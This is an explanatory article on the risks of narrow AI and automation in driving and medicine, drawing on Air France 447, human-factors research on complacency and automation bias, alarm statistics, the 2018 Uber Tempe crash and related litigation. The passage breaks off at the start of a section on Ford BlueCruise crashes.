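# Human-machine systems and the risks of narrow AI in driving and medicine

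## How people and automated systems share a task

A human-machine system consists of people and automated equipment that carry out a task together, and their joint performance matters most. Examples are a driver with a car that keeps its own lane, and a radiologist with a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan. The car's software and the scan-reading program are narrow AI, which is AI built for one kind of task. The operator is the person who works with or supervises the equipment, such as a driver, a test operator in a prototype, an agent who assists cars remotely, a nurse or a doctor. Most of these systems depend on human oversight, which means the operator has the ability and the duty to monitor the automation and to correct or stop it.

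Aviation faced the difficulties of sharing a task with automation early. Airline crews have flown with autopilots for generations, and research on handover, the transfer of control from an automated system to a person, grew largely out of cockpit studies and accident investigations. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 is among the best documented cases. The aircraft's autopilot followed rules that engineers had written in advance, not machine learning, and it switched off that night much as they had intended. The case is relevant to cars and hospitals because the crew, after hours with equipment that worked, had to take over without notice in conditions the equipment could not handle.

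### Air France flight 447

An Airbus A330 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders 23 months later. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the last minutes of the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

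Shortly after two in the morning, Universal Time, the aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet in slight turbulence. The captain had just left for his rest period, with two copilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that regulates engine thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes from which the aircraft measures its airspeed, and the computers had detected that the speed readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also reverted to a backup mode, "alternate law", without the software that normally prevents a stall. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The cure is to lower the nose.)

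The crew regained control of an aircraft near the upper edge of its flight range, at night, with false speeds on the displays and its main protection gone. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for at most 61. Under the written procedure for unreliable airspeed, the crew only had to switch off the automatic systems, set pitch and thrust to known values, and hold the aircraft level while looking for the cause.

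The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up instead, and moved the stick hard from side to side. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. After about ten seconds, his colleague called out that the speed readings had gone, then read out system messages, noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The nose came down, though not far enough. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up, and he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

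Student pilots learn the principles of stall recovery in their first hours of training, so the BEA had to explain why three qualified pilots never applied them. Surprise was part of the reason, and the displays made matters worse. The computers had detected conflicting speeds but displayed no message saying so. Instead, the screen listed the consequences: autopilot off, alternate law, and a maximum speed not to exceed. The speed limit may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times, and at the critical moment indicated nose up.

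The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but when the pilot did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling back up. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had rehearsed the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but they knew the scenario in advance, and it produced none of the messages they received over the Atlantic.

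The BEA compared this crew's response with seventeen similar events on other flights. Those crews also had trouble analysing the situation and rarely called for the procedure, and many thought the stall warning was an error. The BEA therefore thought other crews could also fail to respond to the first, short warnings. It also concluded that when safety depends on the crew, designers assume the pilots will first steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault, but a sudden loss of comprehension can prevent them from doing either.

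### Which parts of a task to automate

"Automated" covers many divisions of labour between people and machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be automated to a different degree. For decisions, a machine at the low end lists every option. At higher levels, it recommends one option and waits for approval, or goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At the high end, it chooses and acts without consulting anyone. A program that highlights a patch on a mammogram automates analysis and leaves the decision to the doctor. An emergency brake in a car automates all four functions for a second or two.

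Flight 447 shows why the distinction matters. Gathering failed because the probes iced over. Analysis still worked, and the computers correctly rejected the airspeed readings. Deciding and acting went back to the pilots, but the system did not show them that it had rejected the readings.

In a companion article, *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman proposed that designers judge each such choice primarily by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. He treated the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action as secondary criteria. On this view, technical feasibility alone is not enough reason to automate a task.

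The car industry uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Three of its levels matter here.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself under set conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
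| 4, driverless operation | Drives itself within a defined area or set of conditions | Need not stand ready to take over |

The levels describe duties rather than driving skill, so a Level 2 car may steer as smoothly as a Level 3 car on the same motorway. At Level 2 the driver has to catch errors that the car may not detect. Many manufacturers therefore add a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to assess whether the driver is attentive and warns or intervenes if not. At Level 3 the car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and issue a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume driving. The time budget runs from that request until the system stops driving or reaches its limit. It has to exceed the takeover time, which ends with the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. At Level 4 no one has to be in the driving seat, but office staff sometimes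 provide remote assistance by responding to the car's requests for help or guiding it without driving it directly.

The pilots of flight 447 had a Level 2 duty, to monitor throughout, and a time budget of zero.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The standard explanation of why such handovers go wrong comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published 26 years before the accident. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but can't automate everything. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, rather than tasks chosen because people do them well. They have to watch the automation and take over from it when something is wrong.

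Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around its target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Yet people usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. The copilot of flight 447 moved his stick from stop to stop, which looks much like the pattern Bainbridge described, but he had hardly ever flown in that control mode, and startle may explain some of it. Researchers call the loss of unaided ability after relying on automation "deskilling", and they have since looked for it among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

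Operators' knowledge also fades, because people retrieve what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first generation of automated plants was relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. Operators also need short-term knowledge of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Manual operators used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge, but someone who must take over at once has to act without it.

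Watching an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even a motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even with perfect attention, an operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer was installed because it decides faster and better than a person. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

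Bainbridge ended this part of the argument by saying that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training that person. The paper proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or else giving them a simulator. It also proposed shutting the process down automatically where that is cheap and safe, and making automatic systems fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, and for such cases Bainbridge suggested that thoroughly rehearsed manual responses could "buy time". The airspeed procedure was meant to do this on flight 447, but the copilots had not practised it enough, or in the right conditions, to carry it out without thinking.

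Bainbridge's argument about attention explains the accident less well. The BEA found no sign of drowsiness in the cockpit, and both copilots reacted within seconds when the autopilot disconnected. Their failures were in skill and understanding. The attention half of her argument better fits cases in which the operator stops looking.

Later authors have mostly confirmed the diagnosis. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three domains, found faster and more reliable technology with the same ironies in it. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, carried the argument over to machine learning. Mica Endsley is an engineer and a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, and her starting point is that learned software changes how the automation comes by its behaviour and leaves the operator's job as it was. She then added five ironies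 of her own:

- AI is still not that intelligent, and copes badly with situations outside its training.
- The more adaptive it is, the harder it is to understand. Nobody wrote down its rules, and an update can change its behaviour after the operator has learned it.
- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its gaps.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is to see its limits and biases. People also tend to anchor on its recommendation and then look for evidence that agrees.
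- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to tell whether to trust it, because fluent answers lack the usual cues about source and certainty.

The first of these is now the most dated, because Endsley illustrated it with the ChatGPT of early 2023 and general-purpose models have advanced a great deal since. It still describes a risk when a narrow system is used on a road layout or a patient group missing from its training data. The other four do not depend on AI being weak. The third and fourth are the more useful part of the list because they get worse as AI improves. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley also said that the ironies matter where an error can injure someone, whereas a poor film recommendation does little harm.

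### Four ways in which attention and judgement fail

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have separate names for several problems that Bainbridge did not distinguish. The distinctions matter because the problems have different remedies.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth, whose work Bainbridge cited, studied it in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. About a dozen times every half hour, the pointer made a double step, which they had to report. They missed roughly one in six of these in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Bainbridge called the task "impossible", which is too strong, because the volunteers still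 noticed most of the double steps at the end. But a driver who misses one in four dangerous errors is no safeguard, and a good car makes mistakes far less often than Mackworth's pointer made double steps.

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that usually works. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the participants knew they had to catch any the software missed. In one group, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for some participants and 9 for others. In the other group, it alternated between the two rates every block. Participants whose software varied soon caught more than 80 percent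 of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low in the constant-rate group. The experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring for the last twenty minutes, and the constant-rate group improved but never matched the other group.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the effect after about twenty minutes under automation in a study with 40 participants. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well and the difference disappeared. People who have several things to do shift their attention away from the task that seems to need it least, which is sensible most of the time, so complacency in this sense has little to do with laziness.

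Automation bias in decision-making means following a wrong automated suggestion (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not point it out (an error of omission). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated mission, some with an automated aid and some with gauges alone, and all of them knew that the gauges were accurate. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, users followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

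*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, so they are not limited to students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. It also reports that practice alone does not remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The review traces both problems to attention. If that is right, telling doctors or drivers to stay critical will achieve little by itself.

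Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it. Volunteers made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, at five levels of control from fully manual to fully automatic, and then the system failed. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people processing information more deeply when they carry out a task than when they watch it being done. The pilots of flight 447 knew for a while what was happening, that the speed readings had gone, but they never understood that the aircraft was stalling.

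People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's beliefs about their situation awareness were only weakly related to their scores on objective measures. A survey of Tesla drivers that she also cites is consistent with this. In it, 46 percent thought that Autopilot, a Level 2 system, improved their awareness, and 45 percent reported that it made them more complacent. Both answers can be honest, because a driver who doesn't have to steer has more time to look around and sometimes uses it. But people who can't tell when their awareness is low won't know when to look more carefully.

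### Does more automation make failures worse?

Endsley concluded from findings like these that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. The psychologist Christopher Wickens calls a related pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance as long as it works but makes the outcome worse when it fails.

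The best statistical evidence on how automation affects human performance comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance after the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. A system that shows a doctor where to look should therefore leave the doctor better able to catch its errors than one that gives a diagnosis.

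Researchers still dispute how general the pattern is, and some of the counter-evidence comes from the same laboratories. In the 1992 gauge experiment, consistent reliability made people complacent, and it made no significant difference whether the software caught 14 faults in 16 or only 9. This does not fit well with the conundrum, but the experiment had only 24 people in four subgroups and could have missed a moderate effect, and 14 out of 16 is far below the reliability of any autopilot. In another experiment in the same report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched single tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes, and found no loss of performance when people took the task back. This suggests that short spells of automation may do no harm, and gives some support to Bainbridge's idea of regular turns at the controls.

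A more basic objection concerns where the evidence comes from. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, doubt that models built on levels of automation describe what operators do in complex real work. They agree with Kaber that the models' predictions often fail to match what observers see in such work, and they want the field to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. Students working with a joystick and four gauges lack the years of experience, the colleagues and the procedures that a control-room crew can rely on. The lumberjack effect may still occur in real work, but a laboratory study can't establish its size there, so a hospital or a car maker has to test its own system with its own users.

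*The ironies of human factors* (2025), by Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, criticises the usual remedies in human factors (training, procedures, design and more automation) for treating the variability of human behaviour as a liability to control. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that few of these remedies would work at all if people did not adapt them as they went along. The seventeen events that the BEA compared with flight 447 give this some support. Those crews also mostly ignored the prescribed procedure, but they landed safely. Some attended to pitch and thrust before anything else. Investigators who start from a crash have to look separately for flights on which improvisation worked.

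### How to count the errors of a test or an alarm

In medicine, the automated part often gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether a patient is becoming seriously ill. Three measures describe how good these answers are. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or reader detects. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be true, which is the measure nurses and doctors experience in practice.

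Sensitivity and specificity belong to the test, at least for a given kind of patient. The positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A test's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are true. If a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity is given to 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent are ill, it finds 90 of the 100 sick people and raises false alarms for 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are true, or about 8 percent. If 20 percent of the people are ill, the same test has a positive predictive value of 69 percent. A developer who tests a product on a ward of very sick patients can therefore report accurate figures, but nurses who use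 it across a whole hospital will find that a larger share of its alarms are false.

Specificity matters most for rare conditions. Raising it from 90 to 99 percent in the first example cuts the false alarms from 990 to 99, and nearly half of all alarms are then true. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would add ten true alarms but leave the 990 false ones. Owners of most systems can trade one measure for the other by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A low threshold misses fewer cases but interrupts more people with false alarms.

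Those interruptions can lead to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore or dismiss alerts after many irrelevant ones. This can cancel the benefit of sensitive software, because a case it detects is still missed if the nurse dismisses the alert. A330 pilots faced a mild version of this problem. In alternate law, moderate turbulence at cruising altitude can trigger a short stall warning that requires no action, and the BEA judged that such warnings were likely to reduce crews' trust in an alarm they rarely hear.

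## The Uber test car in Tempe: a lone operator as the last safeguard

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, which was in control at the time. An operator sat alone behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She began to steer a fiftieth of a second before the impact.

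The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation, but the software was unfinished, so in practice the operator had to supervise the car constantly, as at Level 2.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from where objects of that class usually go and where that object had been so far. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It had no usual path for an object classed as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

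Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It did this repeatedly with the pedestrian. At about 44 mph (71 km/h), the car covered roughly 20 metres every second. In the table, the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are the NTSB's, and the others are calculated from the speeds the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Distance from impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
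|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 73 to 52 m | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
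| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around no longer possible; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane; pause ends, alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Less than 1 m | | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

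The pedestrian was crossing from left to right the whole time. A short series of her positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding the earlier ones. Even classifying her correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement.

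Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians, but the cars' software was not designed to handle them.

### Why the software held back the brakes

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had calculated that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed any emergency response for one second. Uber had built in this pause, which it called action suppression, for emergencies that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. During the pause, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert her when the pause began. The car slowed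 slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. Anyone who sets an alarm's threshold has to weigh false alarms against missed hazards. Uber's worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

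The software's response after the pause is harder to defend. It would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. From 43 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop. Only 22 metres remained when the pause began, and 4 when it ended.

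The car could brake harder than the software allowed. Police tests on that stretch of road measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Full braking at the start of the pause might just have stopped the car in time, and would at least have reduced the impact speed.

The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, which is too little time for anyone to move a foot to the brake. The design worked only if the operator had already seen the pedestrian and acted without being alerted.

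### How Uber removed the other safeguards

Volvo had equipped the XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched both off whenever it took control. Volvo and Uber regarded Volvo's systems as incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

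Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in a good result, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, produced similar results. A standard XC90 approached a dummy pushing a bicycle at the speed of the Tempe car, and either missed it or hit it much more slowly.

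Uber had also reduced the number of people in the car. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road from the driver's seat while a second, beside them, logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

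The NTSB thought a second operator would have helped watch the road and reminded the first what the job was. It gave no measurements of how much a second person helps, and two operators can each rely on the other to watch. Still, a colleague in the next seat would make it harder for an operator to watch television at the wheel.

Supervisors could also have checked on the operator remotely, since every test car had a camera facing the driver's seat. But they rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Through these few checks, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. In the middle of that period, it also cut the number of people in each car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

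Uber's self-driving group employed more than a thousand people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. As long as someone was in the car, Arizona did not require the developer to submit an application or explain how it would keep that person attentive.

Each of these decisions had a practical reason and was tolerable if something else would catch a failure. Disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking was less risky with an alert operator, and relying on one operator was less risky if supervisors checked on her. Uber made the decisions separately, without a safety manager responsible for assessing their combined risk.

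### What the operator was doing

The operator was 44 and had worked for Uber since June 2017. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven this loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

About a quarter of an hour before the drive, the operator took out her phone and put it low in the centre console, out of the camera's view. Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 p.m. until after the crash at 9:58, which covers the whole trip on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, enough to travel more than half a kilometre at 45 mph. It came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

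The operator last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it, when the pedestrian was less than 20 metres away. She told investigators that she had been dealing with the tablet, but it had recorded no input from her since that stretch of automated driving began 19 minutes earlier, and it had displayed nothing that required a response.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. In footage from the car's forward camera, the road looks almost black and the pedestrian appears about two seconds before the collision. Investigators who stood there at night found it much brighter. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, but the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB allowed for the curve the car was leaving and estimated that an attentive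 operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

That estimate probably makes the design look better than it was. An ordinary driver brakes on seeing someone in the road. An operator supervising software that usually brakes must also judge that it won't this time, and Uber wanted its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The operator would have spent some of the two to four seconds waiting to see what the car did.

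The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The evidence fits, except that the laboratory volunteers became complacent when they had several tasks to do, whereas she had only one and brought the distraction with her. If the automation's reliability made her complacent, it did so over the previous 73 laps rather than on that drive. The vigilance decrement explains her distraction even less, because she was looking away from early in the trip, before she had watched long enough to tire of it.

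### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it kept its cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person driving looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. This was an early form of driver monitoring, which car makers now build into Level 2 cars with mixed results.

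Uber also changed the software. It now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact. Uber removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, though only at its new, low speeds. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The incompatibility that had been Uber's reason for switching it off took at most nine months to fix. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

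Uber sold its self-driving group to a competitor, Aurora, at the end of 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in Tempe, and the people who assist the taxis work remotely.

The NTSB had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require a safety report from every company testing automated cars and to evaluate each report. These reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held testing permits in California alone. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order helps the agency learn from failures but doesn't require test programmes to be checked before they start.

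### Who was responsible?

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency explains how crashes happen but does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

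The prosecution seemed to follow a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology. Elish applied the idea to flight 447. Many news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned only lower down that Airbus already knew the speed probes were icing over and had begun to replace them.

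The first headlines after the Tempe crash were about a self-driving car that had killed someone. Coverage turned to the operator after the release of video that showed her looking down. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the operator.

Elish acknowledges that blame does not always fall on the operator, citing the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians could not have known what was happening. The overdoses also came to light slowly, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Blame is more likely to fall on the operator when an accident is sudden and public and the operator was visibly in a position to prevent it.

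One objection is that the operator had real duties and neglected them. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view. She knew that Uber banned phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch a screen. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, made this point in a separate statement. Her neglect also distinguishes her from the crew of flight 447, who were trying to fly the aircraft but did not understand it. Elish's definition requires limited control, and the operator nominally had considerable control over the car.

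The operator had less control in practice than on paper, and Uber could have foreseen why. Research on complacency was decades old, and the company's own spot checks had caught operators on their phones. Landsberg also applied the word "complacency" to Uber's managers, for removing the second operator because things were going well. None of this excuses the operator's failure to watch, but blaming her fully for it does not reduce Uber's responsibility for letting everything depend on her watching. Elish's account fits what the prosecutors did better than it fits the official investigation, which did not present the technology as faultless.

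### Benavides v. Tesla

No jury divided the fault between Uber and its operator, because Uber settled with the pedestrian's husband and daughter within two weeks. The closest comparison is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the driver of a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend.

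In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, described the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The two sides disagree about why the driver's inattention led to a death. The dead woman's estate and her boyfriend say that Tesla misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and told the jury that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The NTSB had warned in its Tempe report that names such as Autopilot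 could add to public confusion about what a car can do.

A jury in a civil case can assign each party a percentage of the fault, so it can hold a driver mainly responsible and the manufacturer partly responsible. That is some evidence against the idea that the nearest person always takes all the blame, although the Tesla driver still received two-thirds of it. A jury dividing the fault in Tempe might well have given Uber a larger share than Tesla's, because Uber chose its operator, trained her, set her duties and had a camera pointed at her, while Tesla doesn't train or supervise its customers.

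The size of the award is a separate dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, and a company can behave badly even when someone else caused more of the harm. The foundation also denies that Tesla's conduct was reprehensible, which is the stronger objection if the evidence supports it. Electrek reported in July 2026 that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. They say that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

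The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit and was still asking it to vacate the verdict on 9 November, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect in the car. If the judges agree, the driver will bear all of the responsibility.

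## Two Ford BlueCruise crashes: why driver monitoring missed inattention

Uber's test cars had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Many Level 2 cars now on sale check the driver automatically instead. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it uses a camera to check them. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, and three people died. In the five seconds before each crash, the monitoring software classified the driver as attentive.

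The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from data that Ford helped investigators extract from the cars. In San Antonio, the driver was looking mostly at a navigation screen. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably looking at her phone, was well over the legal alcohol limit, and was driving 27 mph above the speed limit. The software missed each driver's inattention for a different reason, and a fix for one case would not have worked in the other.

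### What the driver must do and what the camera checks

BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. Hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph in Blue Zones, Ford's name for certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. On most other roads with clear lane markings, drivers can use the same functions with their hands on the wheel.

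Both modes are Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout. In hands-on mode, the car can check that the driver is paying attention by using a camera and by measuring the small forces their hands apply to the steering wheel, but in hands-free mode it has only the camera.

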